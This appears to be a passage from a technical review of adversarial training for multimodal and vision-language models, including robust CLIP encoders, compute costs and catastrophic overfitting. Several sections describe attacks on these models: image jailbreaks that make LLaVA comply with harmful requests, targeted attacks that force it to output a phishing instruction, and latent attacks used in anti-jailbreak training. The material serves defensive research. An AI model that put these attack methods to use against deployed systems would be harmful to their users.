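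Workers had selected the second round's questions to fool retrained networks, so poor scores on them are expected. An adaptive attacker would select inputs in the same way. Workers needed an average of 1.6 attempts per picture in the first round, 1.5 in the second and 1.6 in the third, so retraining did not make the networks noticeably harder to fool.

None of these experiments attacks VILLA with optimised changes to pixels or words. *VLATTACK* (2023) searches for harmful changes to both images and text, but its targets are BLIP, CLIP, ViLT, OFA and UniTAB. Resistance in feature space is poor evidence of resistance to attacks on the input, under which VARMAT scored much lower. A pixel attack on VILLA could also make its fixed detector miss an object or find a false one, which may change the region features far more than the perturbations used in training did.

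### Latent training in multimodal language models

Perturbing embeddings is one form of latent adversarial training, which can also attack a network's deeper layers. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) applies this training to text-only language models. For a harmful request, a 16-step attack perturbs the embeddings and the features at layers 8, 16 and 24 to make a harmful reply more likely than a harmless one. Training then adjusts the weights to make the harmless reply more likely.

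In a model that also accepts images, an attack on deeper layers would no longer be a single-source attack, because the features at the text positions may already contain information from the image. To study one source, a trainer has to perturb that source's features before they mix with the other's.

*Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) adds artificial token embeddings to a harmful request. An optimiser adjusts these embeddings to make the model comply, and the model is then trained to give a safe reply instead. A second loss, on harmless questions about images, is meant to keep the model useful.

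*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses accidental changes in wording. It starts from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks a model's answers and rewards correct ones. A model trained this way can come to depend on the exact prompt template. The paper's method, PIRL, perturbs the instruction's embeddings, leaves the image unchanged and penalises differences between the clean and perturbed predictions. PIRL also trains on five templates and uses a reward that distinguishes wrong answers from badly formatted ones.

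The next table averages their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over seven tests, which include mathematics, medical images and documents.

| Training | Usual template | Changed template |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 52.2 | 49.2 |
| Standard, with five templates | 51.5 | 50.4 |
| PIRL | 52.8 | 52.7 |

Standard reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.3 points, but changing the template removed the whole gain, while PIRL kept its gain. Training on several templates provided part of this robustness without any attack, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show that the adversarial part is necessary. The template changes and rewordings in their tests preserve the question's meaning, so the results do not show resistance to jailbreaks or optimised text.

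PIRL's perturbations affect only the text. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) instead starts with adversarially trained image encoders to defend against pixel attacks.

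## Does adversarial training of the image encoder protect a vision-language model?

Many vision-language models process images with CLIP's image encoder, so adversarial training of that encoder can make several models harder to attack through images. This training protects them reasonably well against small pixel changes, especially when the encoder is trained on attacked images from the start. It gives almost no protection against attacks on text.

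### One encoder in many models

CLIP has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, which output feature vectors of the same length. Training on 400 million captioned pictures makes a picture's features similar to those of its own caption and different from those of other captions.

To classify an image, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a cat". CLIP chooses the class whose text features have the highest cosine similarity to the image features. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on those classes.

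Suppose each feature vector has only two numbers, with "cat" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1). A cat picture with features (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.8 to "cat" and 0.6 to "dog", so CLIP answers "cat". A pixel attack that moves the picture's features to (0.6, 0.8) changes the answer to "dog".

CLIP only compares its two sources, but LLaVA and OpenFlamingo fuse them. Both pass CLIP's image features through connecting layers to a language model, which also receives the user's text. Because these models use the same frozen encoder, they share its weaknesses. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, computed attacks on OpenFlamingo and tried the resulting images on LLaVA, which has a different language model. LLaVA's CIDEr score for captioning pictures from the COCO dataset fell from about 115 to 25.5. CIDEr measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed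 100.

LLaVA scored 108.8 on the same attacked images when they replaced its encoder with one of their adversarially trained versions, without retraining the language model or the connecting layers. This was an easy test because the attack had been computed on the original encoder, but they also attacked the new encoders directly.

### TeCoA and FARE

Schlarmann and colleagues compare two ways of making a trained CLIP encoder more robust. The older one is TeCoA, or text-guided contrastive adversarial training, by Mao and colleagues. It is per-branch training on images with a frozen text encoder. For a picture $x$ of class $y$, the image encoder minimises

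$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_k))/\tau\big)},$$

where $z$ is the attacked picture, $t_k$ is the prompt for class $k$ and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates the classes.

The other method is their own, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), which uses neither labels nor text. Its loss is

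$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original encoder. The attack pushes the features away from their original clean values, and training pulls them back.

In the example above, FARE moves the attacked features from (0.6, 0.8) back towards (0.8, 0.6). TeCoA could instead move them to (1, 0), which gives a better "cat" score but may lose other information about the picture. Cosine similarity ignores length, so TeCoA's loss is the same at (0.8, 0.6) and (8, 6). But LLaVA's connecting layers receive the unscaled features and were trained on the original ones.

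FARE's loss discourages both kinds of change. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if fine-tuning shifts an image's feature vector by a distance $d$, the image's cosine similarity to any text changes by at most $2d$ divided by the length of the feature vector. For a vector of length 10, a shift of 0.5 can change the similarity by at most 0.1.

They trained both methods for two passes through ImageNet, using ten-step PGD with a budget of 2/255 or 4/255. Each cell below gives the clean score, then the score under attacks of up to 4/255. The last column averages two captioning scores and two question-answering accuracies.

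| Image encoder | ImageNet | 13 other datasets | LLaVA, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 / 0.0 | 73.1 / 0.0 | 76.2 / 1.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 / 37.3 | 60.0 / 27.0 | 61.6 / 19.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 / 16.6 | 67.0 / 20.5 | 71.1 / 20.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 / 44.3 | 54.2 / 31.9 | 55.2 / 24.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 / 33.3 | 61.1 / 32.4 | 65.0 / 26.3 |

TeCoA did best on ImageNet, whose labels it had trained on. On the other datasets, FARE's clean accuracy was about seven points higher. With the larger training budget, FARE also appears slightly more robust on those datasets, but nearly all of that lead comes from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images on which both encoders performed at chance level. Without PCAM, their average accuracies under attack differ by less than 0.1 points.

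Both methods did much better against attacks meant to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as an instruction to visit a phishing site. With the original encoder, a 10,000-step attack succeeded on all 150 attempts at 2/255. With either encoder trained at 4/255, the same attack failed on all 150 attempts, even at 4/255. Forcing a particular sentence is harder than making an answer wrong, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate LLaVA's answers are under attack.

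Later fine-tuning methods try to preserve more of CLIP's original training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) credits FARE with reducing TeCoA's overfitting but uses text guidance in its own method. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) follows CLIP's pretraining recipe during adversarial fine-tuning and reports that robustness transfers better and clean accuracy drops less. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the original text encoder's responses to set a limit on how far each image's features may drift.

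### Does training on image attacks help against text attacks?

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* tests transfer between images and text most directly. Its method, MMCoA, described earlier, uses one loss for attacked images and another for attacked text. It never pairs an attacked image with attacked text because, the researchers argue, two corrupted inputs cannot guide each other.

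They fine-tuned a small version of CLIP on each of four datasets in turn and tested it on the same dataset. The image attack was PGD with a budget of 1/255. The text attack, BERT-Attack, could replace one token in the class prompt, usually part of the class name. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | Image attacked | Text attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
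| None | 59.16 | 0.79 | 13.65 | 1.80 |
| Clean data | 64.57 | 3.88 | 17.61 | 3.47 |
| Image attacks (TeCoA) | 63.29 | 41.47 | 15.84 | 11.96 |
| Text attacks | 51.54 | 3.14 | 50.75 | 8.01 |
| Image and text attacks (MMCoA) | 67.79 | 46.58 | 41.34 | 30.02 |

Under text attacks, the original CLIP had an accuracy of 13.65%, compared with 15.84% after training on attacked images and 17.61% after fine-tuning on clean data. Training on attacked images therefore added no protection beyond that of clean fine-tuning. The paper compares against the original CLIP and concludes that image training helps against text attacks on all four datasets. The next table gives the cross-source transfer in percentage points, with clean fine-tuning as the baseline.

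| Dataset | Image training, text attacked | Text training, image attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | −4.2 | −35.1 |
| CIFAR100 | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| TinyImageNet | −4.9 | −3.6 |
| ImageNet | −1.8 | −0.7 |

Image training had negative transfer to text attacks on every dataset, but much of this reflects lower clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, for example, text attacks left both the clean-trained and the image-trained network with 38% of their clean accuracy. Relative to clean accuracy, image training hardly affected vulnerability to text attacks. This makes sense because TeCoA is designed to update only the image encoder. In AVOD, by contrast, later layers process camera and lidar features together, and training on one sensor made attacks on the other more damaging.

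The large negative value on CIFAR10 is harder to explain. Fine-tuning on clean data alone raised accuracy under image attacks from 9.32% to 63.93%, while text training raised it only to 28.85%. The training settings may have contributed. Training with only MMCoA's image loss, which is almost the same as TeCoA's, gave 32.64% accuracy under image attacks on ImageNet, well below TeCoA's 41.47%. Differences of a few points between these networks are therefore weak evidence of transfer.

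Training on both sources gave much better protection when both were attacked, even though MMCoA never trains on pairs in which both are attacked. The paper reports both 30.02% and 22.89% for what appears to be the same ImageNet test, but even the lower figure is almost twice TeCoA's. Accuracy under text attacks was lower, however, at 41.34%, compared with 50.75% after training on text attacks alone.

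### New classes and image search

The protection against text attacks did not carry over to new classes. The researchers trained on ImageNet, then tested each network on 15 datasets, including ImageNet. When both the image and the text were attacked, average accuracy was 4.64% for the original CLIP, 19.96% for TeCoA and 22.00% for MMCoA. Against text attacks alone, none of the methods improved much on the original. One possible reason is that training on altered class names teaches the network particular substitutions for ImageNet's thousand names, which help little with other names.

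This text attack is also artificial. In zero-shot classification, the person running the classifier normally writes the class names, so an attacker would need access to that list. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which adversarially trains CLIP's text encoder, leaves out token replacement because it often changes a sentence's meaning.

Image search is a more realistic test, because outsiders may supply both the pictures and the captions. The MMCoA paper tested search on COCO with Co-Attack, which alters the caption and then moves the image features away from both the altered caption and the clean image. The table shows the percentage of searches in which the correct result came first.

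| Encoder | Find the caption | Find the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 3.94 | 1.73 |
| TeCoA | 10.94 | 7.40 |
| MMCoA | 13.22 | 7.39 |

Adding text attacks to the training slightly improved searches for captions but didn't improve searches for pictures. Both networks had trained on ImageNet class names rather than full captions, so the test doesn't show what training designed for image search could achieve. *Robustness in Both Domains* reports that a robust text encoder improves searches for pictures when the text is attacked. The paper combines image and text encoders that were trained separately, and warns that attacks optimised on both sources together could still succeed.

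### Adversarial training from the start

The largest gains in robustness to image attacks have come from attacking images during pretraining. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a new CLIP model, ΔCLIP, this way in *Double Visual Defense* (2025), using DataComp-1B, a collection of web images and captions. They first trained the text encoder on clean data and froze it. They then altered each image to match the wrong captions and trained the image encoder to match it to the right one.

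Training began with 5.12 billion samples at low resolution and two attack steps. It continued with 512 million samples at medium resolution and three steps, then 128 million at high resolution and four steps. The budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last.

On ImageNet, ΔCLIP kept 60.0% accuracy under attacks of 4/255, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE. The difference was much larger on Stanford Cars, where the models must distinguish types of car: ΔCLIP scored 88.0% under attack and FARE 12.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the older methods overfitted to ImageNet, which is far less varied than web data. But ΔCLIP did worse than FARE on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, scoring 5.0% under attack compared with 11.1%.

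They also put ΔCLIP into LLaVA. In one version, they then trained LLaVA itself on attacked images to predict the correct next word despite the attack. The table gives clean scores followed by scores under attacks of 8/255. VQAv2 is a set of questions about pictures.

| LLaVA's image encoder | COCO captions | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.7 / 2.6 | 71.5 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 94.0 / 25.0 | 61.8 / 22.4 |
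| FARE | 106.8 / 30.4 | 66.4 / 20.7 |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 / 76.4 | 74.8 / 41.1 |
| ΔCLIP, LLaVA also trained on attacks | 108.6 / 81.3 | 69.5 / 52.4 |

These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from adversarial pretraining, because ΔCLIP is also larger than the other encoders, takes higher-resolution images and was trained on different data.

### Is closeness to CLIP the problem?

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* makes a fairer comparison. Its main robust encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, has the same architecture as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA, and the researchers retrained FARE at the higher resolution. They tested each encoder in LLaVA on 500 pictures from each of two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. The table gives average clean scores, then scores under a strong attack of 8/255. The attack tries several correct answers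 as targets and runs again wherever the first attempt did too little damage.

| Encoder | Adversarial training data | Captions | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.6 / 0.0 |
| FARE | ImageNet pictures | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5 / 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet with labels | 54.3 / 7.3 | 36.6 / 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | Web pictures with captions, then ImageNet | 85.7 / 34.4 | 45.8 / 22.4 |
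| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web pictures with captions | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9 / 25.9 |

With a weaker attack of the same size, FARE scored 39.0 on captions instead of 13.0, so results from different attacks are not comparable.

Training a language model with every candidate encoder would be slow, so the researchers first ran a faster check. They learned a linear map from each robust encoder's features to CLIP's, then tested zero-shot classification under small attacks. The AdvXL encoders did well and the classifiers trained only on ImageNet did poorly, which matches the later results in LLaVA. But the researchers tested only a few of these encoders in LLaVA, so they would need to compare more before the check can replace full training.

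The paper argues that methods such as FARE limit robustness by keeping the features close to CLIP's. Its experiments do not isolate that effect, because FARE also used far less training data. Training with FARE's loss on web-scale data would separate the two explanations. The paper also claims that training on both images and text matters more than scale. But ViT-B/16 is smaller and was trained only on ImageNet, so its poor result does not show that large-scale training on images alone would fail.

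There is better evidence that the final ImageNet stage does harm. AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H differ in whether they went through this stage. The COCO score was 106.3 on clean pictures and 43.9 under attack with the stage, compared with 122.7 and 57.2 without it.

### Training the language model on attacked images

Adversarial training of LLaVA itself works only if the image encoder is already robust. With the original CLIP encoder, it reduced the average caption score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8, and LLaVA scored zero under the strong attack. Wang and colleagues also report that their attempt with an ordinary CLIP encoder failed completely.

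With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised accuracy on questions from 25.9% to 30.2% and the caption score from 41.6 to 43.5 under the strong attack. On clean data, it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and the caption score by 4.0. The researchers froze the encoder and trained the connecting layers and language model. When they also updated the encoder, the caption score under attack dropped to 35.1. This experiment is a clearer test of training only the later layers than the odd-one-out experiments, and it suggests that such training can improve the robustness of a model that has a robust encoder but can't substitute for that encoder.

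Adding random noise to the image is a defence that needs no training. It made LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder about as robust as the adversarially trained models. It also helped when the attacker averaged the loss over many noisy copies of the image. The researchers say this protection does not extend to fully adaptive attackers, so it is not a substitute for a robust encoder.

### Loss of fine detail

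Adversarially trained encoders often lose details that take up only a few pixels. TextVQA consists of questions about writing in pictures, such as signs and labels. In the 2026 study, FARE lowered LLaVA's clean accuracy on this test from 42.9% to 31.0%, a relative loss of 28%, compared with 11% on VQAv2. A plausible reason is that small pixel changes can alter letters, so an encoder that learns to ignore such changes becomes worse at reading.

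Web-scale adversarial training avoids most of this loss. AdvXLCLIP-H scored 42.3% on clean TextVQA images, whereas AdvXL-H, which had the extra ImageNet stage, scored 21.0%. Wang and colleagues report 45.1% with ΔCLIP and 46.1% with an original CLIP encoder of the same resolution. But under the strong attack, AdvXLCLIP-H scored only 17.8%.

Accuracy still drops on some other detailed tasks. On EuroSAT, clean accuracy was about 62% for the original CLIP, 38% for ΔCLIP and 18% for FARE. Robust encoders can also make LLaVA more likely to report objects that aren't there. On POPE, which tests for this error, Schlarmann and colleagues measured an F1 score of 84.5 with the original encoder, 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA. The 2026 study found a smaller drop with AdvXLCLIP-L, from 86.4 to 83.4.

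### Larger changes and attacks through text

An encoder that resists changes of 4/255 may fail against larger ones. Wang and colleagues repeated the exact-sentence attack with changes of up to 16/255, making 60 attempts per model. The attack succeeded 65.0% of the time against LLaVA with FARE and 26.7% of the time with TeCoA. TeCoA's lower rate is partly misleading, because its captions under smaller attacks were also less closely related to the pictures. Against the version of LLaVA that used ΔCLIP and also trained on attacks of 8/255, the attack succeeded only 3.3% of the time.

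At this size, attacks on the most robust models put visible fragments of the target sentence into the pictures. Training an encoder to ignore small pixel changes can't solve this problem, because a model that reads signs correctly will also read an attacker's writing. Wang and colleagues suggest also training on pictures with misleading text.

Robust encoders also reduce jailbreaks, in which an altered picture makes the model comply with a harmful request. At 64/255, such pictures made LLaVA comply with 36 of 40 requests when it used the original encoder and 23 when it used either TeCoA or FARE. Without an attack, it complied with 12 to 14, so a robust encoder can't make an unsafe language model safe. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

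Attacks on the user's text bypass this defence. LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder and sends text directly to its language model, so even a robust CLIP text encoder would not protect it. The jailbreak tests paired altered images with ordinary harmful requests rather than optimised text. Neither Schlarmann and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested attacks on LLaVA's text, and the 2026 study optimised only images. It is therefore unknown whether a robust image encoder would help LLaVA against an attacker who alters both the image and the text.

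## What does the training cost in compute and clean accuracy?

Training that attacks three sources with ten-step PGD at every update can take more than 30 times as much compute as ordinary training. One-step attacks take much less compute, but a network trained on them can suddenly lose its resistance to stronger attacks while still resisting one-step attacks. Adversarial training also often lowers clean accuracy. In the experiments on fusion networks, clean scores changed by anything from a small gain to a loss of almost half.

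### Counting passes

Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass per update. Each attack step takes another pair of passes, because it needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, therefore estimate that training with $K$-step PGD takes about $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training.

The table extends this count to $k$ sources, assuming that every pass runs through the whole network, all passes take the same amount of compute, and the trainer reuses no results.

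| Scheme | Passes per update | $k=3$, $K=10$ | $k=3$, $K=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-branch, alternating or joint | $K+1$ pairs | 11 pairs | 2 pairs |
| Worst-source | $kK$ pairs, $k$ forward, 1 backward | 30 pairs, 3 forward, 1 backward | 3 pairs, 3 forward, 1 backward |
| Summed, with a clean loss | $k(K+1)+1$ pairs | 34 pairs | 7 pairs |

A joint attack takes no more compute than an attack on one source, because a single backward pass computes the gradients for all sources. Worst-source training needs three extra forward passes to compare the finished attacks.

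Alternating training saves less computation than the table suggests. It needs 33 pairs to attack each of three sources once, about as much computation as one summed update, but it updates the network three times instead of once. Per-branch training saves computation by leaving out the other sources.

Measured training times are somewhat lower than these counts predict. For an image classifier on CIFAR10, Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes for training with seven-step PGD, which is 6.9 times as long rather than the predicted 8. One likely reason is that an attack step doesn't need weight gradients.

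### Reusing features and freezing encoders

In a network with separate encoders, an attack on the lidar leaves the camera features unchanged, so the trainer can compute them once and reuse them at every attack step. If three encoders each take 30% of the computation and the fusion layers take 10%, a step against one source takes 0.4 pairs. An alternating update then takes 5 pairs and a summed update about 14. A joint update still takes 11 because every encoder's input changes at each step. Early fusion doesn't allow this reuse because the sources share their first layers.

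Freezing the encoders saves little time, because attacks on the raw input still require backpropagation through them. A backward pass computes gradients for both the features and the weights. If each set of gradients takes as much compute as a forward pass, counted as one unit, a summed update with ten-step attacks on three sources takes 72 units, 60 of them for the attacks. Even if the encoders account for nearly all the computation, freezing them removes only about 8 units, or 11%. Training only a small share of the weights, as Yang and colleagues report for KITTI, therefore mainly reduces memory use rather than training time.

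Perturbing an encoder's output saves compute because gradients don't have to pass through the encoder. In the example above, ten attack steps through the fusion layers alone would take the compute of 1 pair instead of 10. However, the network then never trains on attacks that start at the raw input, and VARMAT's scores were much lower against those attacks.

### Free and fast adversarial training

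Tu and colleagues trained their detector with free adversarial training, a method from Shafahi and colleagues. Each backward pass provides the gradients to update both the network and the perturbation. The trainer repeats each batch $m$ times in a row so that the perturbation can develop. It also divides the number of passes through the dataset by $m$, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training. The attack on each new batch starts from the previous batch's final perturbation.

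Training on CIFAR10 with $m=8$ repeats took 785 minutes and gave 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.82% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Seven-step PGD training gave 87.25% and 45.84%, respectively. Reducing the repeats to $m=2$ raised clean accuracy to 91.45% but lowered robust accuracy to 33.92%.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to the one-step attack and added a random start. Their method, fast adversarial training, works as follows:

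1. Draw a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Take one FGSM step from there and cut the result back to the budget.
3. Update the weights on the attacked batch.

This takes two pairs of passes per update. The next table shows their results on CIFAR10 with a budget of 8/255. All runs use the same techniques to speed up training and are tested against a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

| Training | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Minutes |
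|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, no random start | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 78.38 | 46.18 | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

In Wong and colleagues' table, PGD training is 4.6 points more robust than the best run of the fast method, but takes between five and six times as long. They nonetheless describe the fast method as equally effective.

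### Catastrophic overfitting

Two of the one-step runs had the highest or nearly the highest clean accuracy but scored zero under attack. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

It happens when the loss curves so sharply around an example that a single step passes over the region where the loss is high. Suppose the loss is 0.2 on the clean input, 3.0 at half the budget and 0.1 at the full budget. FGSM uses the gradient at the clean input, where the loss is rising, to take one step of the full budget, and ends at a loss of 0.1. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the peak. Training on the FGSM example then does almost nothing to improve the network, because the loss on that example is already low.

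Random starts reduce the risk but don't remove it. According to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), they help because they make perturbations shorter on average, so FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate. The benefit disappears at larger perturbation budgets and can also disappear with longer training. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. A later variant, N-FGSM, adds more noise at the start, but *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that it also collapses at larger budgets.

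In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a CIFAR10 network every 100 batches to observe the collapse in robustness. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Moving from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, so the training loss does little to push the optimiser back towards the averaged weights.

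### Recent attempts to prevent the collapse

To prevent collapse, Pan tests the network with ten-step PGD after each epoch and resets it to the averaged weights if robust accuracy falls more than eight points below its best. Two of four CIFAR10 runs collapsed without resets, compared with none of four with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

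The four protected runs are limited evidence for the reset itself, because three never triggered one. Pan notes that four successes are statistically consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%. The method also cannot fix plain FGSM training, whose averaged weights drift too. One other run lost its robustness on test data but still looked robust on validation data.

Other recent papers examine different possible causes of the collapse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. They propose fine-tuning or partly reinitialising a collapsed network to repair it, and discouraging unusually large weights. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) focuses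 on training examples whose loss falls under an FGSM attack. A few such examples appear before the collapse, and the proposed method, AAER, penalises them.

The claim that AAER eliminates the problem did not hold up in Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which retrained over 20 methods under the same conditions. Pan reports that a version of AAER averaged 8.74% accuracy under AutoAttack on Tiny-ImageNet in the benchmark, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, so some runs must have lost nearly all their robustness.

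The table shows some of the benchmark's other results. Both accuracy columns for CIFAR10 and the column for Tiny-ImageNet are percentages.

| Training | CIFAR10, clean | CIFAR10, AutoAttack | CIFAR10, seconds | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36 | 50.49 | 7,027 | 19.77 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 | 2,605 | 19.88 |
| FGSM-PCO | 84.69 | 48.52 | 2,997 | 11.24 |
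| FGSM-RS | 77.66 | 43.09 | 1,902 | 16.33 |
| Plain FGSM | 69.17 | 37.28 | 1,996 | 14.87 |

LIET, a one-step method that Pan and Yao helped develop, nearly matches PGD and takes less than 40% as long. Neither FGSM-RS nor FGSM-PCO, two of the base methods in the VARMAT experiments, was reliable across both datasets. Plain FGSM avoids a score of zero because the benchmark keeps each run's most robust checkpoint, usually one from before a collapse.

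Preventing the collapse can also eliminate the saving. GradAlign, which penalises disagreement between gradients at neighbouring points, took 35,944 seconds on Tiny-ImageNet, longer than PGD. Methods that reuse past perturbations can need a lot of memory. On the same dataset, FGSM-PGI used 18.57 GB, compared with 4.56 GB for FGSM-RS. In a fusion network, a method that reuses perturbations would have to store them for every attacked source.

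### Is the collapse a danger for fusion networks?

Three arXiv searches found no test of catastrophic overfitting in a multimodal model. Research on image classifiers suggests the problem may be less severe when only a small part of a network is trained. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found FGSM much more stable in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. When only a final linear layer was trainable, FGSM avoided collapse at budgets up to 32. Training fusion layers on top of frozen encoders is similar, although those layers are usually more complex than a linear classifier.

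Transformers may also be less vulnerable. *SORA* (2026) found little sign of the usual distortion of the loss in small vision transformers. The experiments used small datasets, so the result may not hold for large vision-language models.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* trained its camera and lidar detectors for 25 epochs with Wong and colleagues' one-step method. The tests used PGD, a multi-step attack, so a complete collapse of robustness would have produced scores near zero. A partial collapse could still have contributed to the poor results of per-branch training. Comparing one-step and multi-step scores for each sensor during training would show whether it did.

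Worst-source training could make a collapse harder to correct. If the network stopped resisting multi-step camera attacks but still resisted one-step ones, the one-step camera loss would be low, so training would use lidar attacks and leave the camera unprotected. Occasionally using a multi-step attack to select the source would avoid this.

### Why robustness can lower clean accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that clean and robust accuracy can conflict even in a simple setting. They attribute the conflict to robust classifiers learning different features than ordinary classifiers do.

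An example with strong and weak features, like those in Tramèr and Boneh's proof, shows how this can happen. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label in 90% of examples. A hundred weak features each equal 0.3 times the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features has the correct sign 99.9% of the time, so it predicts the label better than the strong feature does on clean data.

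An attacker who can shift every value by 0.6 reverses the weak features, and a classifier that uses their average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. Relying on the strong feature for robustness lowers clean accuracy by about ten points.

If the weak features are camera pixels and the strong feature comes from the lidar, training against camera attacks makes the network ignore the camera. A detector that uses only the image would not help in this example, because an attacked image looks exactly like a clean image from the other class.

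The conflict may be less severe elsewhere. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proposes robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier labels extra data for training the robust one. The paper also cites a model in which the conflict disappears for small perturbations with unlimited data. In other experiments it cites, training on small perturbations reduced clean error. VILLA's gains from tiny changes to embeddings fit this pattern.

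More training can also preserve clean accuracy, but it requires more computation. Wang and colleagues attribute the large drops in clean accuracy of earlier robust CLIP encoders to short fine-tuning on ImageNet. Their pretraining of ΔCLIP took about 18 billion pairs of forward and backward passes, including the attack steps, compared with about 28 million for two epochs of ten-step adversarial training on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Most of ΔCLIP's passes used low-resolution images, so the computation differed by a smaller factor than the number of passes.

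### Comparing the reported changes

The table lists clean scores from the main experiments. The first four rows are for early-fusion models from *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*.

| Training | Task and score | Source attacked | Training budget | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-branch | Waymo detection, mAP | Camera | 2 brightness levels | 0.361 → 0.200 |
| Per-branch | KITTI detection, mAP | Camera | 2 brightness levels | 0.478 → 0.411 |
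| Per-branch | KITTI detection, mAP | Lidar | 0.3 metres | 0.478 → 0.398 |
| Joint | KITTI detection, mAP | Camera and lidar | Both of the above | 0.478 → 0.424 |
| Odd-one-out | KITTI cars, average precision | Camera, lidar and stereo separately | 16/256 | 93.6 → 90.6 |
| VARMAT with FGSM-RS | CMU-MOSEI, accuracy | Video, text and sound features together | 1% of feature size, shared | 78.83 → 79.15 |
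| VILLA, base | VQA, accuracy | Image and word features separately | Steps of length 0.001 | 72.91 → 73.67 |
| TeCoA | 13 image datasets, accuracy | Image | 4/255 | 73.1 → 54.2 |
| FARE | 13 image datasets, accuracy | Image | 4/255 | 73.1 → 61.1 |

The VARMAT row can't be compared with any other because its starting score comes from a network that had already undergone joint adversarial training, so the row shows only the effect of adding the penalty. VILLA's perturbations are too small and too far from the raw input to compare with pixel attacks. The odd-one-out row uses the same driving dataset as the three rows above it, but it covers only cars, adds a third source and changes the fusion layer as well as the training.

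TeCoA and FARE can be compared with each other because they start from the same encoder and use the same budget and tests. Their losses in clean accuracy also include the effect of fine-tuning on ImageNet and testing on other datasets.

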